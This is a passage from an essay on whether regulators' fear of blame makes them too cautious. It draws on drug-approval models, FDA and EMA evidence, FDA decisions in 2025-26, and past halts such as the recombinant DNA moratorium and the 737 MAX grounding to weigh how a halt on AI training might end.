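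The rest of the formula is a deduction for the value of waiting for more evidence. S(t) is the agency's remaining uncertainty about the danger, and σ is the chance variation in the trial results. F″ reflects how much more the agency gains from good news than it loses from bad news. Good news allows it to approve, while bad news does it little harm because it can keep waiting. Early in a review the uncertainty is large, so the barrier is well below ten injuries a year, and the agency holds back drugs that already look worth approving. The barrier rises towards ten as evidence accumulates. Because the formula squares the uncertainty, halving it cuts the deduction to a quarter if nothing else changes.

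Waiting is worth so much to the agency because Carpenter treats approval as irreversible, with no option to recall a drug. A real agency can order a harmful drug off the market, but by the time the drug has done enough damage to justify a recall, observers will have concluded that the agency made a bad decision, and the recall will not change their minds. Leaving out recalls is still a simplification, since the public might forgive an agency that acted quickly on a side effect nobody could have foreseen. If it did, the agency would have less to fear from approving early, and reviews would be shorter.

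The agency in this model is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about average outcomes. Even so, the chance that it approves a drug at the very start of a review is zero. An official who doesn't fear uncertainty would still choose some delay while learning, and society can also benefit from waiting for evidence.

Blame asymmetry enters the model through A. Suppose approval would be worth 100 to the agency if it felt the public's full benefit, but it feels only a twentieth of that benefit because the patients who would gain are silent. The break-even danger then falls from ten injuries a year to one every two years. This is the same distortion as a blame ratio of 20, but the agency can also prolong its refusal indefinitely.

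Carpenter's model also implies that familiarity speeds up approval. An agency that has seen many products from one company is less uncertain about the next. It may approve that company's drug sooner than an unknown company's, even if the familiar company has a somewhat worse safety record. A panel that judges a single ban once cannot build up such experience, so its uncertainty would shrink more slowly.

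### What stops endless review

An agency that cared only about avoiding harm could "review submissions forever", as Carpenter puts it, or reject them all. In the model, political demand for the product prevents this, because delay brings pressure from patients and companies, who lobby both the agency and the politicians who oversee it.

The payoff A therefore depends on who wants the drug and how well they can organise. Carpenter calculates political demand by multiplying the number of patients by the share whom the drug would cure and who have no other treatment, then by the number of people who will lobby for each patient. If 100,000 people have a disease, a new drug would cure 40% of them, and two people will lobby for each, the political demand is 80,000. If an older drug already cures half the patients, demand falls to 40,000, because Carpenter assumes that patients who have a treatment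 stop pressing for another. Expected future drugs reduce demand further. His main example of high demand is AIDS patients, who had few treatments and were well organised.

That assumption could matter for a halt on AI training. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models, and satisfied users might put little pressure on anyone to permit better ones.

Higher political demand leads to faster approval, and the effect is largest for borderline products. In a simplified calculation in Carpenter's proofs, the average wait is proportional to 1/(δA − µ), where δA is the break-even danger and µ is the drug's true danger. If the break-even danger is ten injuries a year, a drug that injures nine people a year waits eight times as long, on average, as one that injures two. If political demand rises by a fifth, the break-even danger rises to twelve, and the average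 wait for the more dangerous drug falls by two-thirds. The agency is certain to eventually approve a drug exactly at the break-even point, but the average wait is infinite.

If the true danger is above the break-even point, the agency may never approve the drug, though its estimate could still fall to the barrier by luck. The agency in the model cannot reject a drug, only keep reviewing it, and for some drugs the review never ends. Carpenter points out that the FDA works similarly, since it calls a drug "not approvable" and lets the company come back with more data. A panel in charge of a ban could likewise keep it forever without voting to make it permanent.

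Whether such an outcome is a mistake depends on how closely A matches the public's interest. If A matches it well, the products stuck in review mostly do more harm than good. If A is too low because the people who would benefit are unorganised or do not know what they are missing, some of the stuck products are worth having, and the agency wrongly delays them for ever.

### When "never" follows

In the threshold formula, any finite blame ratio leaves the threshold above zero, so enough good evidence will bring the probability of harm below it. A finite blame ratio alone therefore cannot explain why an expert would never agree to lift a ban.

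If nobody blames officials for delay, they may never approve, but only if approval brings them no other reward. The formula counts only blame, so in this case the blame ratio is infinite, the threshold is zero, and officials refuse unless harm is impossible. An official might still approve for the sake of credit, a promotion or a grateful industry. Carpenter's payoff A covers all these motives together with relief from political pressure. If A is zero, the break-even danger is also zero, and the agency never knowingly approves anything that would harm anyone.

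Even a little concern for the public prevents this. Suppose officials give every life a weight of 1 for its own sake, plus 19 for the blame they would get if it were lost to a wrongful approval. Suppose also that nobody blames them for delay. They then weigh harm at 20 and lost benefit at 1, so their threshold is 0.5%, the same as for officials with a blame ratio of 20. That threshold is very strict but possible to meet.

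The other possibility is that no obtainable evidence can bring the probability of harm below the threshold. This happens in the last column of the table above, where the tests have a blind spot that more testing cannot remove. A halt on AI training could also have this effect by making the evidence impossible to gather. In Carpenter's model, by contrast, trial results keep arriving for as long as the review lasts.

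A lack of new evidence can also lead officials to approve. If they know that nothing more will arrive, they have no reason to wait, and the deduction in the barrier formula disappears. They should then approve at once if their estimate of the danger is below the break-even point. If it is above that point, they will refuse for as long as the stakes and their incentives stay the same. Officials who mistakenly expect better evidence soon can also wait indefinitely, even when they would approve on what they already know.

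The qualification about stakes and incentives matters over decades. The panel with a blame ratio of 20 and tests that miss one dangerous product in a hundred will never approve while the benefit is a tenth of the harm. If the benefit grows fivefold, the threshold rises from 0.5% to 2.4%, and the panel approves after seven passes. Its refusal is therefore permanent only if present conditions last, and anyone predicting a permanent ban also has to argue that they will.

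### When officials fear the applicant

The argument so far assumes that blame falls mainly on wrongful approvals. Two economists have modelled officials who fear complaints, and in both models the bias can favour the applicant, depending on who can expose which mistakes.

Leaver (2007), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, modelled a commission that regulates an electricity company. The company's costs are either high or low, and only the company knows which. The commission sees imperfect evidence and can be tough, by moving to cut prices, or generous, by leaving them alone. Some commissioners judge the evidence better than others. All want to make the right decision, but they also want a good reputation with their peers and future employers. The company makes it known that it will publicise any tough decision that is wrong and keep quiet about generous ones.

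Suppose half the commissioners are able and judge costs correctly 90% of the time, while the rest do so 60% of the time. An employer who knows nothing more about a commissioner sees a 50% chance that he or she is able. A tough decision raises that estimate to 60% if it proves right and lowers it to 20% if it proves wrong. For commissioners who are tough when the evidence supports it, the estimate after a tough decision averages 56% if they are able and 44% if they are less able. A less able commissioner would therefore do better to be generous, which leaves the estimate at 50%.

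Less able commissioners who care enough about their reputation are therefore sometimes generous even when the evidence favours being tough. They are not always generous, because if they were, employers would conclude that every tough commissioner must be able, and toughness would become the way to get a good job.

The bias reverses if critics expose only the generous mistakes, and it disappears if all mistakes come to light or if none do. Applied to drugs, the model supports the FDA's critics where injured patients can expose a wrongful approval and nobody can prove a wrongful delay. Officials who doubt their own judgement would refuse drugs to avoid being exposed. But where a company can prove that a refusal was wrong and nobody notices wrongful approvals, the same officials would approve drugs for the same reason.

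Leaver tested the idea on 99 electricity companies in 39 American states between 1982 and 1990. Commissioners with short terms will soon need another job, so they should worry more about their reputations and be less willing to open a review that might lower prices. Under the rival theory, that companies buy off regulators, commissioners with long terms should be the less willing ones, because companies have more time to build corrupt relationships with them.

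The results fit the reputation theory. Lengthening terms from five years to six was associated with an average rise of about 6 percentage points in the chance of a review. The rise was 12 points where companies' costs had fallen the most, and there was no change where costs had risen the most. In states that shortened commissioners' terms, the chance of a review fell immediately by about 20 points. The immediate drop counts against the alternative explanation that long-serving commissioners hold more reviews because they have learned how to.

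Households also paid less where terms were longer, by about 0.07 cents per kilowatt-hour for each extra year. Leaver puts the saving at roughly $20 per household a year. That assumes a household uses about 31,000 kilowatt-hours a year, which probably includes all fuels. At a more typical 9,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity, the saving would be about $6.

The study is decent evidence against the bribery theory and weaker evidence for the theory that regulators fear complaints. It did not measure complaints or reputations, and it counted all reviews, including those that companies had requested. Still, few studies have tested a theory of this kind on many regulators over several years, and the bias this one found favoured the companies.

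*The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (Prendergast, 2003) studies officials who grant or refuse something that every applicant wants, such as a green card or a medical procedure. Applicants contest wrongful refusals but don't report wrongful grants, because they benefit from them. An official can therefore avoid trouble by approving everyone.

Suppose an official's judgement is right 90% of the time, and in one case the evidence points towards refusal. If the official refuses, there is a 10% chance that this is wrong, and if it is, the applicant will complain and an investigation will reveal the mistake. If the official grants the request, there is a 90% chance that this is wrong, but superiors will find out only if they happen to check. Refusal is the safer choice for the official only if superiors check at least 11% of uncontested grants. In one version of the model, superiors who weigh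 only the cost of checking against the mistakes it would correct will check 10%, which is slightly too few. The gap is wider for officials who are less sure of themselves. If their judgement is right 60% of the time, superiors would have to check 67% of uncontested grants but would choose to check 40%.

Prendergast shows that agencies can respond by ignoring some justified complaints and checking more of the uncontested grants. They can also make officials take longer, so that officials are more certain when they refuse. As a result, the agency turns down more applicants than it would if its officials were naturally honest. A regulator might therefore be slow because its officials would otherwise be too eager to please applicants, which is nearly the reverse of the explanation the FDA's critics offer.

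The evidence for this model comes from the Los Angeles police, where the benefit people want is to avoid arrest. According to Chicago Booth's *Inefficiency Is a Matter of Perspective*, the department began investigating every complaint against its officers in 1998, having previously investigated 50% to 70% of them. It fired 55 officers that year, up from an average of 13 a year from 1992 to 1997. Narcotics arrests fell by half between 1998 and 2001. The department made other changes after a scandal in its anti-gang squad, so complaints may not explain the whole fall.

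A bigger difficulty in applying this example to regulators is that they provoke complaints by doing nothing. A police officer can avoid a complaint by driving past a suspect, but a drug reviewer has to sign an approval to avoid one from the applicant. The Los Angeles figures suggest that officials will go to some lengths to avoid complaints, but they do not show that officials will take an action they believe to be dangerous.

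Prendergast also limits the model to cases where the people harmed by a wrongful grant do not know about it or are too disorganised to object. That fits an undeserved unemployment benefit better than a dangerous drug, whose victims may have help from lawyers and reporters. A drug regulator can expect complaints about both wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals, and theory alone cannot show which complaints it fears more.

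In both models, the applicant also knows the truth and can get others to see it. An electricity company can open its accounts, and an immigrant can ask a superior to review the file. A company barred from training an AI model can complain, but it has no model to show anyone, and an investigation could not establish that the model would have been safe.

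## How cautious drug regulators are in practice

Only drug regulators' past decisions can show which kind of error they fear more. The most direct test is to compare the evidence they ask for with the evidence that would serve patients best.

### The standard of evidence that would serve patients best

Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, made this comparison for 25 of the leading causes of death in the United States. Trial designers usually aim for a false-positive rate of 2.5%, so a drug that does nothing has a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. They borrowed such figures from other industries, chiefly manufacturing, and apply them to mild and fatal diseases alike. Montazerhodjat and Lo instead looked for the rate that would minimise expected harm to patients with each disease.

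Their model assumes that a drug is equally likely to work or to do nothing except cause side effects. They measure harm on a scale from 0, for no loss of health, to 1, for death. If the regulator approves a useless drug, each patient loses 0.07, a figure based on the national burden of side effects from medical treatment. If the regulator rejects a drug that works, each patient's loss equals the severity of the disease. To calculate severity, they add the year's deaths to the years that patients lived with disability, weighted by how bad the disability was, and divide by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05.

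The trial itself also does harm. If the drug is useless, the people who take it in the trial suffer side effects for nothing. If it works, everyone else has to wait for it. The expected harm is

½ × (N × 0.07 × α + n × 0.07) + ½ × (N × s × β + 0.00004 × n × N × s)

N is the number of people with the disease, n is the number of patients in each arm of the trial, and s is the severity of the disease. α is the false-positive rate, and β is the chance that a working drug fails the trial. The last term is the loss from waiting, which is 4% of the loss from rejecting a working drug when each arm has 1,000 patients. A stricter pass mark lowers α but raises β. A larger trial can lower both, but it takes longer. Montazerhodjat and Lo chose the pass mark and trial size that minimized the total.

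| Disease | Severity | Best false-positive rate | Blame ratio at which 2.5% would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | About 50 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | About 23 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% | About 3 |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | About 1.6 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | About 0.3 |

The last column is calculated from their pass marks, assuming each trial stays the same size. A regulator who uses a 2.5% pass mark for pancreatic cancer acts as though harm from a wrongful approval mattered 50 times as much as an equal loss from a wrongful delay. For prostate cancer, the same regulator acts as though the harm mattered less than a third as much as the loss. The best approval threshold is very permissive for the deadliest diseases. Given a harm of 0.07 and a benefit of 0.71, a neutral panel would approve a pancreatic cancer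 drug even if there were a 90% chance that it was useless.

The standard rate is too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases and too lax for the other five (diabetes, breast cancer, prostate cancer, chronic kidney disease and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease). But those five account for about 74 million cases, compared with 23 million for the other 20 combined. If fear of a wrongful approval had set the standard, it should be too strict for every disease. It looks more like a rule of thumb that nobody has adjusted for individual diseases.

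For 22 of the 25 diseases, the best trial in the model is larger than a standard one designed to miss one working drug in ten. This counts against the common complaint from the FDA's critics that it demands oversized trials. A conventional trial misses about one working drug in five, whereas the best trials miss fewer than one in fifty for every disease but one, and they usually have to be larger to do so. Some working drugs are therefore refused because their trials are too small to detect the benefit.

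The ranking of diseases is more reliable than the exact percentages. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) published a later version under the same title, with ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. Those ranges are narrow, but they rest on questionable assumptions. The model counts the entire burden of the disease as the loss from rejecting a working drug, as if the drug were a cure. If a working drug removed only a tenth of the burden of pancreatic cancer, the best rate in the 2015 model would fall from 27.9% to roughly 3.5%, close to the ordinary standard of 2.5%. Other ways of measuring the benefit can still give a high figure, so the ordinary standard is probably still too strict for the deadliest cancers, but how much too strict is uncertain.

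The model also leaves out drugs that work but have serious side effects, the ones regulators argue about most. It applies one side-effect figure to every disease, although a cancer drug is usually more toxic than a blood pressure pill. If fewer than half of the drugs that reach a final trial work, the best standard is stricter than the table shows. The model doesn't count any effect on confidence in medicines either. In an interview with Pharmaceutical Executive, Carpenter suggested that the FDA's testing requirements create a more trustworthy market as well as a safer one. If doctors knew that a quarter of useless drugs were approved, they might hesitate to prescribe the effective ones.

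Finally, a convention for designing trials doesn't determine how the FDA behaves, because the agency can refuse a drug that passes its trial or approve one that fails.

### The 1962 law and the comparison with Europe

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), Peltzman tried to measure the cost of regulation from the drugs that never appeared. He used earlier trends to predict that companies would have launched about 41 new drugs a year without the 1962 law, compared with the roughly 16 they actually launched. He estimated the value of the missing drugs from the demand for new drugs before the law, then subtracted what patients saved because the law kept useless drugs off the market. He concluded that the net loss was like a tax of 5% to 10% on prescriptions.

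The estimate has two main weaknesses. The first is that the number of new drugs had started to fall around 1959, before the law existed. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) dealt with this by comparing the United States with Britain, which did not require proof of effectiveness during the 1960s. Over the decade, the number of new drugs per unit of research spending fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. Something other than the American law therefore caused much of the fall, though the law probably made it considerably worse.

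Peltzman may also have underestimated the law's benefits. He found little sign that patients had wasted much money on useless drugs before 1962, because doctors seemed to learn which drugs worked. But the law also made the FDA check drugs already on sale. By 1984 the agency had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, and doctors had been prescribing many of them for decades. Peltzman's figure for the net loss is probably too high, although it is hard to say by how much.

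Even a correct figure would be weak evidence that fear of blame makes regulators cautious. Congress wrote the requirement to prove effectiveness, and a reviewer with no fear of hearings would still have had to enforce it.

Comparisons with Europe show more directly how officials behave, because both regulators often review the same drug with much the same data. The FDA once lagged behind Europe in approving drugs, but that has reversed. Downing, Zhang and Ross (2017) found that from 2011 to 2015 the FDA approved 170 new medicines and the European Medicines Agency approved 144. The median review took 306 days at the FDA and 383 in Europe. The two agencies also nearly always reach the same decision. Kashoki and colleagues (2020) found that, of 107 applications both agencies decided between 2014 and 2016, they agreed on 91% at first and 98% in the end.

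This shows that a regulator can become much faster while its officials still face criticism from Congress, television and injured patients. The main changes since the slow reviews of the 1980s were money for more reviewers and deadlines for their work, so even if blame causes delay, the amount of delay can change. None of this shows that the FDA is fast enough, since European officials may fear blame too.

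### When patients can see the delay

If the simple blame story is right, officials should move faster once the victims of delay are visible. The AIDS epidemic is the usual example, and it broadly fits. In 1996 the FDA approved the AIDS drug indinavir in 42 days, a small fraction of the normal time.

The FDA approved AZT in March 1987, a few days before ACT UP, the best-known group of AIDS protesters, held its first demonstration. Melnick (2011), in *Power to the People or to the Professionals?*, reviews Carpenter's history of the FDA. In Carpenter's account, the protesters were attacking the Reagan administration more than the agency, and they overlooked how flexible the agency had already been. New rules for drugs against life-threatening diseases followed within days of the October 1988 protest at FDA headquarters, but officials can hardly have drafted them that quickly.

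The protests probably sped up a change that had already begun. Officials could see that the disease was fatal and had no treatment, and they knew without being told by demonstrators that delay was harmful. This counts against the simple view that officials respond to blame and not to deaths.

The approval of aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, in 2021 suggests that the FDA does not always err towards refusal. The agency could easily have defended refusing it. Biogen, the drug's maker, had run two large trials. One suggested that a high dose slightly slowed patients' decline, and the other found no benefit. In November 2020 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether the positive trial could count as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten of the eleven voted no, and the other was uncertain.

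The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021, after the Alzheimer's Association had campaigned for it. The agency used accelerated approval, which accepts an indirect sign of benefit, in this case that the drug cleared a protein called amyloid from the brain. Montazerhodjat and Lo's looser standard for Alzheimer's does not obviously justify the decision, since one of the two trials had failed altogether and about four in ten patients on the high dose had swelling or bleeding in the brain, though often without symptoms.

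The aftermath fits the blame story much better. Three of the advisers resigned, and two House committees investigated and reported that the process was "rife with irregularities". The European regulator rejected the drug, Medicare largely declined to pay for it, and Biogen dropped it in 2024. Officials were punished for approving the drug, as Schmidt would have predicted in 1974, but the prospect of punishment had not stopped them.

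### Reputation before several audiences

Carpenter's theory of reputation is the main rival to the simple blame story because it fits both regulators' strictness and the exceptions they make. Carpenter argues that officials want to protect their agency's standing, which takes much longer to build than to lose. Melnick quotes him as describing the caution of many agencies as an "aversion to reputational damage". This is close to the critics' view, but in Carpenter's theory officials have several audiences, including medical researchers, companies, patients and Congress, and a decision that pleases one may offend another.

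He told Pharmaceutical Executive that an agency concerned for its reputation will be strict under some conditions and help drugs along under others. He rejects the idea that companies control the FDA, because they and the American Medical Association opposed many expansions of its powers. He also rejects the idea that the agency simply obstructs companies, because it has been flexible about drugs for HIV and cancer.

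The two theories differ most clearly about what happens after approval. An official who fears only the victims of a bad drug should want to withdraw it at the first sign of harm, before it hurts more people. An official protecting a reputation has a reason to hesitate, because withdrawing the drug means admitting that the approval was a mistake. The evidence here favours Carpenter's theory. Melnick writes that FDA reviewers who had staked their reputations on a drug were reluctant to accept that they had been wrong. An FDA epidemiologist complained that reviewers came to see an approved drug as their "own child". When studies linked the arthritis drug Vioxx to heart attacks, the FDA responded cautiously, and Merck itself withdrew the drug in 2004.

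Professional rivalry also contributed. The reviewers were mostly clinical pharmacologists, who trusted randomised trials. The evidence against Vioxx came partly from epidemiologists, whose methods the reviewers trusted less and whose field had less prestige inside the agency. Experts' standards of evidence can therefore lead them into either error, keeping a drug off the market for lack of a trial or later leaving it on sale because the evidence of harm isn't the kind they trust.

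Carpenter's history does contain a striking example of blame asymmetry, but the FDA created it. The agency could not supervise all medical research itself, so it relied on some 5,000 local boards to vet experiments on people. It encouraged them to be tough by reviewing only their approvals, so a board member could get into trouble for letting a dangerous study go ahead but not for blocking a useful one. The FDA could have inspected a sample of refusals too.

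The FDA has also helped decide which victims the public hears about. In 1937, a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide killed about a hundred people. By Melnick's account, most were African-American men who had taken it for venereal disease, but the FDA steered attention to a photogenic white girl from Oklahoma. The agency was asking Congress for more power at the time, and Congress granted it in 1938. In this case, the FDA created some of the visibility that the critics treat as outside officials' control.

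The reputation theory's weakness is that it can explain almost any decision after the fact. A refusal can be explained as the FDA protecting its standing with scientists, and an approval as protecting its standing with patients. Predicting a decision requires knowing in advance which audience matters most. Carpenter's formal model includes a measure of patients' political demand, but the broader theory has no such measure for scientists or politicians. Melnick adds that the theory does not easily explain why the FDA's power had declined by 2010.

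Even so, Carpenter's theory fits the evidence better than a fixed bias towards refusal. Such a bias cannot explain the approval of aducanumab or the slow response to Vioxx unless other audiences and other fears are added, which would make the explanation a version of Carpenter's theory.

### Child deaths and a stricter vaccine policy

The FDA's decisions since 2025 have been unusually erratic, and they provide examples of both errors, or at least of both accusations.

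On 28 November 2025 Vinay Prasad, the head of the FDA's centre for vaccines and gene therapies, told his staff that Covid-19 vaccines had killed at least ten children. In his memo, *Deaths in children due to COVID-19 vaccines and CBER's path forward* (2025), he called this "a profound revelation" and wrote that the true number was higher because doctors do not report every death. The FDA released the memo with the section on future policy blacked out, but BioCentury's *FDA’s Vinay Prasad, in his own words* (2025) printed it in full. Under the policy in the memo, most new vaccines would need randomised trials showing that they prevented illness. Makers of pneumonia vaccines, for example, would have to show that their vaccines reduced pneumonia, though possibly after approval, instead of only showing a rise in antibodies as before.

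A staff review dated one week later, which Senator Johnson (2026) released in May, gave a weaker account of the deaths. The reviewers studied 96 reports of children who died after vaccination. They classified no death as certainly caused by a vaccine, two as probably caused and five as possibly caused, meaning that another explanation may be equally likely. Five of these seven children had inflammation of the heart muscle, a known risk of these vaccines. The reviewers judged 62 deaths unlikely to be connected and could not assess the other 27. They wanted the label to mention fatal cases. CIDRAP's *Manufacturing a scandal* endorses that recommendation but argues that the review does not support Prasad's memo.

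The vaccines saved children on balance if they prevented more deaths than they caused, but nobody can directly observe how many they prevented. KFF Health News' *Inside the FDA's Vaccine Uproar* reports that more than 2,100 American children have died of Covid-19. If the vaccines killed ten children, they had to prevent more than ten deaths, which is less than 0.5% of that toll. If they killed a hundred, the threshold is still only about 5%. Prasad called such comparisons flawed, because the number of children who died of Covid-19 does not show how many a vaccine would have saved. He also asked specifically about healthy children, who had less to gain, and the danger to the heart was greatest in young men and boys. These are fair reasons to doubt that every healthy teenager needed every dose, but weak reasons to suspect that the programme killed more children than it saved.

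A blog post, *The FDA kills far more people than vaccines do*, accuses Prasad of counting the deaths a vaccine causes but not the deaths that come from withholding it. That is slightly unfair, because he did raise the question of lives saved. He said nobody knew the number, since no adequate randomised trial had measured it. But he was willing to count the ten deaths, which were also uncertain. In the threshold formula, declining to estimate a benefit has the same effect as setting it to zero.

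The episode supports the premise that identifiable deaths carry more weight than statistical ones, but it gives much less support to the idea that officials act out of fear. Prasad was assigning blame, and nobody was going to blame him for vaccines that others had authorised in 2021. He had also published criticism of Covid-19 boosters for young men in 2022, before he joined the agency. The simplest explanation is that he believed what he wrote and worked for a health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who was receptive to it.

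Caution did not protect him from blame either. KFF's *FDA Memo Linking COVID Vaccines to Child Deaths May Boost Uncertainty* (2025) reports that twelve former FDA commissioners criticised the memo's claims, and House Energy and Commerce Democrats (2025) objected that the changes would make it harder to get vaccines approved. The stricter policy has not stopped every new product. An FDA panel unanimously supported Moderna's flu vaccine, according to a headline in BioPharma Dive's *Vaccine development*.

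### Rejections and reversals for rare diseases

In his memo, Prasad also complained about the opposite error. He wrote that some earlier directors had thought it right to overrule reviewers and approve gene therapies "that do not work because of patient demand". He named no product, but the description fits Elevidys, a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle disease that mainly affects boys. Prasad's predecessor, Peter Marks, approved it over staff objections.

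In 2025 two teenage boys died of liver failure after taking Elevidys. In July the FDA pressed the manufacturer to stop all shipments. Ten days later, after protests from families and patient groups, it let shipments resume for patients who could still walk. Prasad lost his job almost at once and got it back in August. Officials had partly lifted a ban on a product with known victims. The families had sons who were losing the ability to walk, knew which drug they wanted, and had political allies. Few people who would benefit from an unapproved drug are in that position.

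Regulators should generally face the most blame for delay when a disease is rare, since the patients are few, well informed and often organised. The FDA's new leadership had promised these patients flexibility. According to Bloomberg Government's *Drugmakers Wrestle With FDA Oversight of Rare Disease Treatments*, one of the first proposals from Marty Makary, who became commissioner in 2025, was a route to approval without a randomised trial. Yet the agency then turned down a series of treatments because of how companies had tested them. Citeline's *Mixed messages from FDA* lists several, including a cell therapy for heart disease in Duchenne patients and a gene therapy for Hunter syndrome, an inherited disorder that damages the organs and often the brain.

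The fiercest dispute was over AMT-130, a gene therapy for Huntington's disease that surgeons deliver into the brain. Its maker, uniQure, had compared treated patients with similar patients outside the trial, and believed the FDA had accepted this approach. In November 2025 the agency changed its position. It later asked for a trial in which some patients would undergo sham surgery, which BioWorld reported could add two to three years. Even experts with no fear of blame could disagree about this request. Sham surgery would make it easier to distinguish a real effect from a placebo effect or from differences between the groups, but it would put some people with a fatal disease through an operation that cannot help them.

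Companies usually keep quiet about such decisions, but this time, as AgencyIQ noted, the two sides argued in public. *FDA's handling of rare disease therapies criticized in Senate hearing* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes a session on 26 February at which senators and witnesses attacked the agency for inflexibility and for nearly two dozen rejections. On 29 April, a different Senate subcommittee held a hearing on whether health officials had ignored signs of harm from Covid-19 vaccines. Congress had changed since Schmidt's day, and the Senate had now held hearings on both kinds of error, too much caution and too little, within nine weeks.

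Makary defended the rejections in BioSpace's *Makary Defends FDA’s Decision-Making Amid Contentious Rare Disease Rejections*. He described a therapy that surgeons deliver into the brain and said the FDA was "pressured" to approve it after the agency found no benefit. He also pointed to the investors who stood to gain. This is a fair point, because a company whose share price depends on approval will complain whether or not its drug works. Complaints about a delay are therefore poor evidence that the delay is unjustified, just as a child's death after a vaccination is poor evidence that the vaccine caused it.

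In April the agency refused Replimune's melanoma treatment for the second time. Prasad resigned on 1 May, POZ reports, and Makary left the same month. Analysts quoted by BioSpace did not expect a new commissioner to reverse the Replimune decision. But according to Live in the Future's *50 Boys a Year*, the FDA reversed its position on Replimune's drug, AMT-130 and the Hunter syndrome therapy between late May and 22 June. If that account is right, the three reversals came within weeks of a change in leadership, too soon for any company to have run the new trial the agency had wanted.

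In October the FDA (2026) announced a new framework for rare diseases. *FDA 'reset' continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs* (Jensen, 2026) describes it as an attempt to make reviews more flexible. It is too early to know whether the framework will work, or whether it will let through ineffective drugs.

The year's decisions show that the FDA's caution depends heavily on who is in charge, which can change quickly, though nobody can yet say which of the decisions were mistakes. *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* (Gardner, 2026) reports that the agency began December under its third leader of the year. A ban that lasts for decades would see many such changes of leadership, and its opponents would need only one sympathetic set of officials to lift it.

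## Halts that were lifted and halts that lasted

When an official lifts a ban and harm follows, critics can quote the warning that justified the ban. If blame makes officials slow to approve drugs, it should make them even slower to lift bans, and perhaps stop them from ever lifting one. Seven halts from the past fifty years offer a rough test. For each halt, it helps to know who decided whether to lift it, what evidence they wanted, who visibly lost from it, and how long it lasted.

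### Recombinant DNA

In July 1974 a group of American scientists led by Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, asked colleagues everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which is DNA spliced from different sources. One kind could have given harmless bacteria resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would have joined DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause tumours, to DNA from bacteria or other viruses. Nobody had the legal power to enforce the halt, but Berg (2004) writes in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* that scientists universally observed it.

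The following February, about 150 scientists from thirteen countries met at Asilomar in California to decide what should happen next. They faced the same lack of evidence that an AI halt would face. Fredrickson (1991) explains in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that the answers would ultimately have to come from the experiments that looked hazardous. Berg concedes that the scientists had few data to support a defensible judgement. When James Watson, who had signed the original appeal, called for an end to the halt, Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked him what had changed in six months.

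They knew little more about the danger than before, but the meeting produced precautions that people could accept while still disagreeing about it. The biologist Sydney Brenner argued for "biological containment", using microbes too feeble to survive outside the laboratory. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the rules that followed in 1976. One category of experiment required bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside, and the most dangerous work required airlocks and protective clothing.

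On the last morning Brenner proposed testing support for a sentence that ended "the pause is over", and an overwhelming majority raised their hands. The halt had lasted seven months. Four or five people opposed the fuller statement at the end of the session. One of them, Watson, had wanted fewer restrictions, so the opponents were not necessarily defending the halt.

The scientists who ended the halt were also the ones it was hurting. Berg writes that they "had a stake in having the science move forward". On the evening before the vote, a panel of lawyers told them about negligence and liability, and one suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with authority over their rules. By Fredrickson's account, this made them more determined to show that scientists could finish what they had started. Fear of outsiders therefore pushed them towards lifting the halt. Science for the People,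 a watchdog group that included molecular biologists, sent an open letter asking for the halt to continue until the public had more say, but the conference did not formally discuss it.

The public argument came afterwards. *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, also from the National Library of Medicine, counts at least twelve bills in Congress between 1976 and 1979 to regulate the research, none of which passed. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the work, wrote the rules that replaced the halt. It substantially eased them only in January 1979, after experiments with the standard laboratory bacterium had done no harm. By then, almost four years had passed since the end of the seven-month halt.

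Berg reports that hundreds of millions of experiments have since caused no documented harm to public health. In hindsight, the halt was a wrongful delay, but it was short and covered only some experiments. Berg thinks it ended well partly because scientists settled the matter before a permanent opposition formed.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Regulators grounded Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes within five months had killed 346 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was among the last to act, two days after its Chinese counterpart. Investigators found that in both crashes, software had repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high.

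This gave the FAA something specific to check. Boeing rewrote the software so that it compared two sensors, acted only once each time they agreed that the nose was too high, and could not overpower the pilots. FAA pilots flew test flights in the summer of 2020, and regulators from Canada, Europe and Brazil helped assess the new training for airline crews. Stephen Dickson, who ran the FAA and had been an airline pilot, flew the aircraft himself that September. On 18 November he signed the order that ended the grounding, twenty months after it began.

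The FAA lifted this ban despite unusually strong reasons to fear a wrongful approval. The victims were identifiable, relatives took photographs of them to congressional hearings, and a House committee blamed the FAA for originally approving the aircraft. Another crash would have ruined Dickson. But the grounding was costing Boeing roughly $20 billion, airlines had hundreds of parked aircraft, and everyone knew they were waiting for Dickson's signature.

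The FAA resisted at least some of the pressure. In December 2019 it told Boeing that the company's timetable for returning the aircraft to service was unrealistic, and Boeing's chief executive lost his job the same month. The FAA took almost another year to finish its checks.

China's regulator could examine the same repair, but it did not clear the design until December 2021, and Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights on the aircraft until January 2023. The pandemic had cut demand for flights, and China was in a trade dispute with the United States. Either could explain the extra two years better than doubts about the software.

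### Gain-of-function research

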